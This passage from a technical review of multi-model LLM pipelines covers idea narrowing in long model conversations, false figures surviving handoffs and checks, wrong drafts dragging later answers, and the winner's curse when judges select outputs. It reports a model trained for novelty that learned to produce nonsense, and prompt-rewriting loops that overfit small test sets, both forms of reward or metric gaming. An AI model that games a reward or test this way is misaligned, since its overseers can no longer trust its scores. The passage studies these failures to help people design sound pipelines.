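| Training that rewards diversity | Higher at first only | Higher |
| 1, 5 or 10 members | No clear change | Lower in 4 of 4 |
| Other software for running the group | No clear change | Lower in 3 of 5 |
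| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | No clear change | No clear change |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. At temperature 2, the models wrote strings of broken words in several languages, which have much the same embeddings as one another. The result is therefore weak evidence about the range of ideas in readable text. Moderate temperatures generally gave the most movement within a run, but none reliably improved on the standard 0.9.

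Mixing model families is more relevant to research pipelines, where people often combine models in the hope that their tendencies will cancel out. A group of one GPT-4-mini, one DeepSeek-V3 and one Phi-4 reached an average late distance of 0.249. Groups of a single model reached 0.219 with DeepSeek-V3, 0.346 with GPT-4-mini and 0.405 with Phi-4. The mixed group therefore fell within the range of the single-model groups and well below Phi-4, and separate mixed runs resembled each other more than the standard runs did. This result comes from three runs of one mixture of older models, so it is a reason not to assume that mixing models automatically produces variety, but it is weak evidence about other combinations.

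Only one change increased the distance between runs, and Kong and colleagues do not count it as a remedy. They trained a small model, Qwen-7B, during the conversation with a reward for saying something different. At each step the model wrote six candidate replies, and each candidate $j$ earned

$$r_j = 0.7\log(1-s_{\text{recent},j}+\varepsilon) + 0.3\log(1-s_{\text{start},j}+\varepsilon).$$

Here $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the similarity to the last two rounds and to the other copies' output, $s_{\text{start}}$ is the similarity to the first three rounds, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A further term penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour, but no term directly rewarded making sense, and the model learned to write nonsense. One run kept returning to "next step" in English and Chinese, and another to the word "mathematical". Since each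 run produced different nonsense, the distance between runs rose by 0.259.

The distance from the start also rose, by 0.403. Taken alone, this would have looked like a success, but most of the gain came from one early jump. Measured from the second interval instead of the first, the gain was 0.094, which was not distinguishable from chance.

The other failures are less conclusive than they may appear from the table, because a useful effect can easily go undetected with three runs per condition. An explicit instruction to avoid earlier topics increased the distance from the start in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the increases was significant. For Phi-4, a different program for managing the group increased it by 0.200, which was also not significant. The many reductions in distance between runs also need caution, because all the prompts tried on one model are compared with the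 same three baseline runs. If those three happened to be unusually far apart, every alternative would look worse.

Some reductions in the distance between runs can be explained by a shared topic. The condition most like a research pipeline used prompts that assigned the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper" and asked for new research directions. These prompts lowered the distance between runs in all four models, significantly in three, but runs that all discuss research will naturally be closer together than runs with no set topic. It is more worrying that in two models, these conversations also stayed closer to their own starting points, even though the branch keeper's job was to keep minority ideas alive.

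### One model is enough

The same early movement and later levelling off appeared when a single model read and continued its own output. The distance from the start did not differ reliably between conversations with one member and those with three in any of the four models. The narrowing therefore does not depend on models agreeing with each other. Steering Llama 3 8B away from flattery reduced its tendency to endorse a stated opinion by 58%, but its conversations moved no further from the start than they had without steering.

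Groups may have added a little variety. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, separate runs of a single model were significantly more alike than separate runs of a group of three. This is compatible with a group adding some variety at the start and later losing the ability to add more.

Kong and colleagues suggest that feedback through the prompt causes the narrowing. Whatever dominates the conversation fills the text the model reads, so the model is likely to produce more of it. They fed transcripts to Llama 3 8B and examined its *induction heads*, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed them more likely. In 61% of 759 cases, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common earlier. This shows a mechanism that could produce the narrowing in one small model, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism does so in the other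 models.

In the same study, 92% of the most common early words were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rarest. Part of that gap would exist in any text, since a word that occurs once has few chances to reappear.

If exchanges between models settle into attractors, each model has its own. A classifier trained on short conversations could still identify which of the five models had written a given round of a long conversation, with 97% accuracy.

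### Similar answers without a conversation

Different models can give similar answers even before they see each other's output. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. If the models in a pipeline start out this similar, combining them may add less variety than their number suggests.

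Two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity and still express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so the excess similarity is real, but the raw scores exaggerate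 it.

Reading the answers gives a clearer picture than the embeddings do. Of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 models in the original study, 90% used a river and 4.5% used a thief, the next most common image. That is heavy concentration, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has a proper human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid volunteers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

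In a test of 15 newer models, asking for the voice of a startling poet, or for a metaphor that most models would not choose, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance, and the labelling model failed to classify far more answers than before. A designer can spread the answers out by rewording the request, but it is uncertain how many new ideas this adds.

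### Groups with a task

New ideas are hard to find in idle conversation, but studies that give groups of models a research task are more encouraging. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), adding models, lengthening the exchange or widening the range of personas made the proposed ideas more diverse, and more varied critics made the final proposals more feasible. However, the quality ratings came only from GPT-4, so it is unclear whether researchers would have agreed.

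The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, a simulated community of scientists that scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for a single-agent system. The best version had eight members and ran for five rounds, but adding more agents did not always help. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) links a collective failure in idea generation to the way the agents are coupled. In its test, agents with personas such as "The Skeptic" debate a topic before an editor writes up one proposal. The process is repeated 50 times for each of 20 topics to check whether separate debates end in the same proposal.

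The good and bad results may partly describe different stages of a conversation. Five rounds fall in the early period when Kong and colleagues' runs were still moving away from their starting point, and 1,000 rounds extend far beyond it. The studies also measure different things. A discussion that stays on its question should stay close to where it began, and two notes that answer the question in opposite ways can have almost the same embedding. A new proof of an old theorem might barely change the embedding. Kong and colleagues say they did not test whether groups of models can produce new knowledge.

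For a research pipeline, this favours short exchanges among several separate groups, each with different source material, over one long conversation. Kong and colleagues added unrelated text to the prompt every 30 rounds, which shifted the conversations only briefly, but they did not store that text in the models' memory. Relevant sources that stay in the prompt could well do better, though the experiment did not test them. A designer can check whether the conversation itself helps by giving one model the same budget for independent proposals and having someone who knows the field count the distinct ideas in its proposals and in the groups' proposals.

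## How a false statement survives from one pass to the next

The rewriting experiments started from sound texts and measured what was lost or altered. A pipeline can also pass on a statement that is false from the start. Later passes may build on that statement and eventually drop it from the text, even though the conclusion still depends on it.

### One false figure in twenty drafts

Suppose the 20 drafts in the invented pipeline discuss whether a city should pay to insulate its older homes. In a trial, insulation cut gas use by 12%, but one draft in the first round gives the figure as 18%. The city's older homes use 1,200 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of gas a year, and the city wants to cut that by 200 million.

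| Round | What the note says | What a checker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial found that insulation cut gas use by 18%. | Look up the trial and find 12% |
| 2 | Insulation would save 216 million kWh a year. | Divide by total gas use to get back to 18%, then look up the trial |
| 3 | Insulation alone would meet the city's target. | Redo the whole estimate from the sources |
| 4 and 5 | The city can put off replacing old boilers. | Judge whether the advice fits the rest of the note |

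At 12%, the saving would be 144 million kWh and the city would miss its target. The final advice is therefore wrong because of a number the note no longer contains, and a reader who checks the note only for consistency will not find the error.

Checking stays easy if the note keeps the percentage next to the result. But when Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model relay an article about libraries, percentages were among the first details to disappear. A trace log would lead a checker back to the round-one draft, but only if the checker suspected an error.

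Selection is most likely to remove the false figure in the first round. If Model D's scores have nothing to do with the figure, the draft that contains it has a 4 in 20 chance of becoming a seed. If it does, every writer reads it. Suppose that half of the next 20 drafts repeat it. The chance that all four new seeds are free of it is then only

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 4\%.$$

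By this time the figure may appear in drafts by all three writers. They all copied it from one seed, although the three models appear to agree independently.

### How quickly errors become hard to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this kind of concealment in a four-stage chain that writes financial reports. The "researcher" extracts figures from company filings, the "analyst" calculates changes and ratios, the "writer" produces a 300- to 500-word report from the results, and the "reviewer" checks the report for consistency. Only the researcher has access to the filings. GPT-4o-mini filled all four roles for 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with expert answers.

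After the researcher's step, a program planted 346 errors. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined the output of every step. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source, and a separate program compared the numbers with reference answers, evidence from the filings and the researcher's unaltered output.

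| Text examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the program | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned figures into calculations, as in round two of the insulation example. The reviewer made little difference. In the final version, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) got past both detectors.

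Some of the 82 errors that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected may instead have dropped out of the text. In a later run without checks, about 39% of the planted values were missing from the final report. At the first step, the two detectors together flagged 97.7% of the errors and missed about eight, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every error was detectable there.

A better model helps only up to a point, because a wrong number can be plausible. In the paper's running example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The higher figure looks normal for a company of that size, and the writer even attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. When Singh and Pawar had other models look for the errors in the researcher's figures, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71%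 to 98% of the false percentages, many of which were absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts.

### Checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar next ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: one with no checks, one with a single check after the last model, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was the same kind of program, which compared numbers with reference values. At the handoffs, the program also marked wrong numbers and gave the next model the correct ones.

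With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, and 18.6% of reports contained none of them. With one check at the end, the figures were 58.4% and 20.0%. With checks at every handoff, they were 16.2% and 68.6%.

This comparison can't establish the paper's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because nobody corrected the errors that the end check flagged. The end check therefore could not have lowered the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference from the chain without checks is probably chance. A fairer comparison would have sent the flagged report back for correction. The first experiment provides better evidence for checking early, since the number-matching program found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's figures and 67.1% in the final version.

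The checks also had a list of correct values, which few research pipelines have. A check added to a pipeline that writes prose needs the source documents and a way to find the relevant passage. The checks allowed numbers to differ by up to 2%, and the experiment included no errors smaller than about 5%. Smaller errors would probably have been harder to catch.

Correcting the errors had a small drawback. In 87 of the 266 cases that a check flagged, a later model removed the false number without supplying the right one, leaving a gap. The reports' internal consistency, rated from 1 to 5, was 3.93 with checks at every handoff, 4.16 with no checks and 4.44 with the end check. The end check did not change the reports, so the difference between the last two scores suggests that the rating varies by a few tenths from run to run. The rating also did not measure accuracy, so a smooth report built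 on a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

### Multiplying the escape rates

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar subtract these from 100% to get "escape rates" of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and multiply them to predict how many errors survive:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

The result, about 11%, is well below both the 16.2% that survived in this experiment and the 23.7% from the first one. The paper's definitions explain why these shares differ:

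| Share of the 346 errors | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10.6% | The product of the three escape rates |
| 16.2% | False values still in the final report, after checks and corrections |
| 23.1% | Errors that none of the three checks flagged |
| 23.7% | Errors that neither detector flagged in the first experiment's final reports |

The product is too low because the checks mostly flagged the same errors. If $E_k$ means that an error gets past check $k$, the correct formula is

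$$P(E_1, E_2, E_3) = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2).$$

The paper calculates each escape rate over all 346 errors, but to multiply the rates, the second should cover only errors that got past the first check, and the third only errors that got past both. The first check flagged 261 errors and all three together flagged 266, so the last two added only five. Of the 85 errors that got past the first check, 80 (94%) also got past the other two, while multiplying the paper's rates assumes that 43% would. With the correct rate, the result is $0.246 \times 0.94$, which gives the 23.1% in the table.

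Overlap between the checks explains the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% better than Singh and Pawar's account does. They attribute the gap to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B", which the checks failed to match, but the measured rates already count failed matches as escapes.

The survival rate can be lower than 23.1% because a model may leave out a false number that no check flagged. Some flagged errors also survive if the next model doesn't apply the correction. The 23.7% comes from a different model in a chain without handoff checks, so the two figures are close only by coincidence.

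The escape rate of 89.3% also makes the third check look worse than it was, because only 24.6% of the false values were still in the text by then. The check flagged 10.7% of the original 346, or about 43% of those that remained, assuming that everything it flagged was still there. By the same calculation, the first check caught 78% of the errors present and the second caught 74%. Checks did therefore become less effective once the writer had turned the numbers into a story.

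The advice to put the first check before any calculation still holds, since the first check accounted for almost all of the reduction in errors. Using the product to estimate how many errors will remain in another pipeline would be risky, because a third or fourth check that uses the same method and reference values as the others lowers the number much less than the multiplication suggests.

### Whether later models repair errors

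Without a formal check, later models can notice mistakes only if they have something to compare the text with. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested a case where they had nothing. Each test text was an invented work handoff with 12 facts, such as who owned a ticket, a deadline and a budget. A model passed on the whole handoff six times, seeing only the latest version each time.

In one test, a program replaced the owner's name with a wrong one (for example, "Felix Okafor" became "Hassan Petrov") after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there after three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. The model copied the right name about equally well in matching chains without the change, where it survived in 86% to 100%.

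The model had little chance of catching the error, because nothing else in the text showed who the real owner was. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts, although for messages in free prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points. The false 18% in the insulation example is more dangerous than an error in an isolated fact such as an owner's name, because a calculation, a target and a recommendation depend on the 18%.

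Zeng also compared five message formats, ranging from free prose to JSON, a standard format for structured data. With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the format hardly mattered, and at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs. Ordinary prose did best when the prompt told the model to include every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. It preserved every fact and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON.

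The format mattered much more with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Instructed prose kept 96% of the facts after one handoff and 82% after six. JSON with fixed headings kept only 80% after one handoff, because the small model had trouble fitting the text into them, but it lost only about five more points over the next five handoffs. The worst format ended at 61%. Designers who use a small model anywhere in a pipeline should therefore choose a format that suits it. No format corrects errors, though, and Zeng ran the wrong-name test only on the small model.

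Models do repair some errors when they have more information. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten familiar topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Every model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers planted no errors in the main experiment, so any mistakes were the models' own. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how unsupported its claims were, combining a comparison with reference facts and a judge model's opinion.

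In the chains of three, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one answer to the next. Models corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, preserved the error in 21% and made it worse in 7%. The share of preserved errors fell from 25% at the first handoff to 18% at the second.

Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models, because the reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama 3 70B always wrote the third. Llama may simply write text that scores better. A separate test with other orders suggests that the order does not explain all of the improvement. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, lower than its 0.417 when it came first.

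The error score can fall without the text becoming more accurate. In the same chains of three, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the error score, but so does deleting a true claim that the scoring method fails to recognise. Jamshidi and colleagues also found that models sometimes "overcorrected" claims that had been right. A model's training data may well cover photosynthesis thoroughly enough for it to correct a mistake on that subject, but they are less likely to include the result of one insulation trial.

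### References over five turns

References contain exact details that a model can garble, and a false reference looks just like a real one. In *Citation Drift*, Seetha Ram (2025) gave four Llama models 12 paragraphs containing 36 real references in total. Over five turns, each model summarised a paragraph and listed its references, explained how they supported the claims, rewrote the text for a graduate student, simplified it for a 12-year-old, and added three related papers. At each turn, the model could still see the earlier ones.

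The stability score compares the sets of references in consecutive turns, $C_t$ and $C_{t+1}$:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\lvert C_t \cap C_{t+1} \rvert}{\lvert C_t \cup C_{t+1} \rvert}.$$

The overlap score is 1 if the references stay the same between two turns and 0 if the turns have none in common. Llama 4 Maverick was the most stable model, with an average of 0.481. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.057, and the other two models scored 0.000. Between 29.3% and 85.6% of the references were fabricated or incorrect, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick did not have the lowest rate of fabrication, which makes sense because a model can repeat a false reference unchanged.

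These figures are a reason for caution, but they are not reliable measurements. Even a perfect model could not score 1 for stability, because the last turn asks for new papers. With three references per paragraph and three additions, the last comparison would give 3/6, and the average over the four comparisons would be 0.875. Seetha Ram also reports a "drift rate", which the paper defines as 1 minus the stability. For Llama 4 Maverick it is 0.197 instead of 0.519, so at least one of the two measures does not follow its formula. Seetha Ram leaves live checks of the papers' identifiers to future work, so the count of fabrications may include real papers outside the original 36.

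The sample is also small. The abstract gives a total of 240 conversations, but four models and 12 paragraphs make 48 conversations of five turns each. Despite these limitations, it is still unsafe to let a model rewrite a bibliography, because an invented reference that slips through can end up in a published paper. A pipeline can avoid the problem by storing references in a separate file that models can cite but not edit.

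### Why a wrong draft can make the next one worse

If a seed in a selection loop is wrong, the next model might do better without it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems either on their own or with one or two wrong solutions from other attempts. They prompted the models to check each solution step by step before writing their own. The eight sets of tasks covered mathematics, science, code and puzzles, but the commercial models did only the mathematics.

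Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong solution. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, dropped from 52% to 18% on ten hard math competition problems. The stronger commercial models lost much less. With one wrong solution, GPT-5's results on four competitions ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6. GPT-5 is already dated, so the typical drop probably overstates the danger for a pipeline built on the best current models.

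Cheng and colleagues studied what the models took from the wrong solutions using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can represent each answer as a tree of operations and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it than answers written from scratch. Even when models did not repeat the wrong answer, they tended to keep part of its structure.

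Models that were told the solution was wrong still did worse on most tasks than they did with no solution to read. When they worked out for themselves that a solution was wrong, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than usual, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy. A judge that adds the comment "this section is wrong" to a seed may therefore help less than a program that leaves the section out.

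Removing the doubtful parts helped in most cases. In one method, a model wrote a plan without seeing the earlier solutions and then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, close to the 47% it reached with no earlier solution. But the method at least doubles the computation and depends on the same model's judgment of what to keep. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error also helped, but the model then made less use of correct earlier solutions.

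The experiment with wrong solutions is harsher than a real loop, which usually contains some good drafts. Correct solutions generally improved the results. But Cheng and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its own answers, right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose steadily when the model instead solved the problem many times from scratch and a program took the most common answer.

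This favours independent attempts over repeated revision, at least for a model this strongly affected by wrong drafts. Majority voting is easy when the answer is a number, but two research notes rarely match word for word, so a program would have to compare individual claims. The vote would still accept a false claim if most of the attempts made the same mistake.

### When more turns help

Repeated revision can improve a model's answers. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their answers over 12 turns, on 50 tasks each in research ideas, code and difficult mathematics. After the first turn, each model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction, such as "improve it" or "elaborate on each step".

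In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Many of the correct answers appeared only in the last few turns. Llama reached about 82% when asked to elaborate on each step, but no more than 22% when asked for an alternative method. Writing out the steps may expose a gap that a short solution skips.

Code showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of the tests on its first attempt, but the pass rate often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Some programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The set-up probably contributed to the failures, because later prompts left out the original task. A model improving code without knowing the task can easily change a name or an output that the tests require.

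Asking for novelty made the research ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible later. Asking for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to the top marks for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these marks, so they don't show whether a researcher would have found the ideas useful.

The gains in mathematics also call for some caution. Software tested the code, but a Gemini model with access to the correct answers graded the mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 82% on these hard problems, ahead of Claude's 76% with the same instruction. That result is surprising, so human graders should check a sample of the solutions before anyone relies on the size of the gain. A fair test would also give the model 12 fresh attempts at each problem, since some of the improvement may come from having more chances to find the answer.

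## Why selected outputs look better than they are

More attempts give a model more chances to write a good draft, but they also give the judge more chances to overrate a mediocre one. Keeping the highest-scoring drafts doesn't separate the good from the overrated. The resulting overestimate of quality, known as the winner's curse, follows from simple arithmetic, which can also be used to estimate its likely size.

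### Luck in the top score

Write the judge's score for draft $i$ as

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the draft's true quality and $E_i$ is a random error that averages zero. Suppose that Model D in the invented pipeline now scores from 0 to 100, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that all 20 drafts in a round are equally good and deserve 60. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about $1.87 \times 5 \approx 9$ points too high. The pipeline reports a 69 for a draft that is no better than the other 19.

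Writing more drafts inflates the winner's score further. If all the drafts were equally good, the winner would score about 5 points above the average with 4 drafts and 12.5 points above it with 100. A designer who compares the two runs might wrongly conclude that the larger one produced a better draft.

Drafts usually do differ in quality, so now let quality vary with the same standard deviation of 5. The variances add up to 50, the scores have a standard deviation of 7.1, and the winner leads the average draft by about 13.2 points. For bell curves, the expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is

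$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,(s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is really about 6.6 points better than average. Selection did help, though only half of the apparent lead is real.

The noise also lowers the quality of the selected draft. A perfect judge would have found one 9.3 points above average. In this model, the share of that possible improvement that a judge achieves equals the correlation between its scores and true quality, which is 0.71 here. If D scored every draft four times with independent errors and the program used the averages, the winner would be 8.4 points better than average, and 80% of its lead in score would be real.

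The correlation should be measured among drafts that compete with each other. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same one. Picking the highest-scored answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The simple model predicts 27%, and ties may explain the shortfall, as the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%.

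*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking one sound piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it against a single alternative. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the sound work must beat several rivals at once. But a selection loop requires the judge to choose from a group, so the judge's accuracy on pairs will overstate the loop's reliability.

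### What a second score can't reveal

Scoring the winner again with D is an easy way to detect luck in its first score. The second score has a new random error that played no part in the choice, so on average it falls to 6.6 points above the mean.

This doesn't work for a stable preference. Suppose D likes long drafts, and let $T_i$ be the amount that draft $i$ gains or loses because of D's taste:

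$$S_i = Q_i + T_i + E_i.$$

If all three parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5, the winner scores about 16.2 points above average, with each part contributing a third. Scoring the winner again with D removes only the luck, which leaves it 10.8 points above average, twice its real lead of 5.4, and averaging a hundred more scores from D would give the same result.

Even the wording of the judge's instructions can create such a preference. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs without a reference answer, and compared their scores with the results of running the programs. The selected programs' scores were too high or too low depending on whether the instruction was strict or lenient. On the same 300 answers to mathematics competition problems, before any selection, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth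 was 14 percentage points with the strict instruction and 29 with the lenient one, so asking the same judge again with the same instruction would not have revealed the gap.

A second judge with different biases can reveal the first judge's biases, at least where the two don't share errors. A test that involves no judge, such as running the code, is better still.

### A loop that keeps using the same test

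A program can score well on a hard test partly by luck. When the test is small, the program might suit its particular questions better than questions in general, and a loop that reuses those questions in every round keeps selecting programs for that fit.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect by having small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang kept another 600 questions per task outside the loop.

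With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher inside the loop than on the outside questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the Banking77 runs with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the outside questions fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The curse was strong partly because most changes did harm. The first rewrite often improved on the original one-sentence instruction, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error, it will still appear better than the old version 16% of the time, by about half a standard deviation on average.

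An obvious remedy is to accept a rewrite only if it wins by a clear margin. Under simple assumptions (fresh questions every round and independent errors), the best threshold for a single decision is

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite, $e^2$ the variance of the error and $s^2$ the variance of the true effects. If the average rewrite costs 2 points and the error variance is four times that of the true effects, the program should reject any apparent gain below 8 points.

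These stricter rules did not improve complete runs. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky instruction already acts as a threshold, since later versions must beat its inflated score on the same questions. This *lock-in* could block both harmful and good changes, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Using more questions made the loop's estimate of its own progress much more accurate but did not always improve the instructions. For the smallest model, the real gain on TREC rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but the gain on GSM8K did not reliably increase.

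The same thing happened with newer models and GEPA, an established tool for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2, and 38.8 points on TREC, where it was 19.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they do not have this bias.

Checking the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration, on average, from the loops' reported gains. But the typical error of a single check was still 5.7 points, as large as many of the gains a designer would hope to find. Gains are probably harder to measure in a pipeline that writes prose, because random variation in the judging and the judge's preferences add to the error from the choice of questions.

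### Separating selection from rewriting

Selection can also change features that the judge wasn't told to score. If confident drafts tend to win, the next round will contain fewer hedges, even if the writers copy the seeds faithfully. Rewriting also removes hedges, so the total decline in hedges doesn't show which process caused it.

An equation from evolutionary biology by George Price splits the change in two. Let $z_i$ be the number of hedges in draft $i$, and $w_i$ the number of drafts it seeds in the next round. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference in hedges between draft $i$ and those descendants. With bars for averages over the current drafts, the change in the average number of hedges is

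$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{E[w_i\,\Delta z_i]}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance in the first term is negative when drafts with fewer hedges leave more descendants. The second term is the change that rewriting makes.

Suppose a round has four drafts with 8, 6, 4 and 2 hedges, an average of 5. The judge picks the two with the fewest hedges, and the pipeline rewrites each into two new drafts. Each rewrite removes half a hedge on average.

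| Draft | Hedges | New drafts it seeds | Hedges in each new draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The new average is 2.5. Because $\bar w = 1$, the selection term is

$$\frac{0\cdot 8 + 0\cdot 6 + 2\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 2}{4} - 5 = -2,$$

and the rewriting term is −0.5. Selection therefore accounts for 2 of the 2.5 hedges lost, and telling the writers to preserve hedges would address only the other half a hedge.

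The relative contributions of selection and rewriting can change quickly. If the same rules apply for another round, selection removes 1 hedge and rewriting removes 0.5. By then all four drafts have one hedge, so selecting among them has no effect and any further loss comes from rewriting. In a real loop, randomness in the writing would restore some of the variation between drafts.

In the invented pipeline, every writer reads all four seeds, so each new draft has four parents. The simplest approach is to count each seed as an equal parent. The selection term is then the average of the seeds minus the average of all 20 drafts, and the rewriting term is the average of the next 20 drafts minus the average of the seeds. Each term requires the average of a full set of 20 drafts, which someone who kept only the winners can't calculate. This is a good reason to keep a trace log.

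The equation describes what happened but does not explain why. The judge in the example may penalize hedges themselves, or it may favor short drafts, which happen to contain fewer of them. To find out, a designer could have the judge score pairs of drafts that differ only in their hedges.

The same equation applies to quality, but selected drafts tend to score higher than their quality warrants, an effect called the winner's curse. When quality and scoring noise vary equally, the top 4 of 20 drafts score about 9.4 points above average but are only 4.7 points better in quality. If rewriting then lowers quality by a point, the next round starts 3.7 points better than the last. A designer who trusts the selected drafts' scores will expect more than twice that gain.

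### When stronger selection makes the result worse

In the simple model of random error, a higher-scoring draft is always likely to be better, though by less than the score suggests. If the judge also makes systematic errors, pushing for higher scores can make the drafts worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Because collecting human judgments at scale would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used these proxies to choose the best of many answers.

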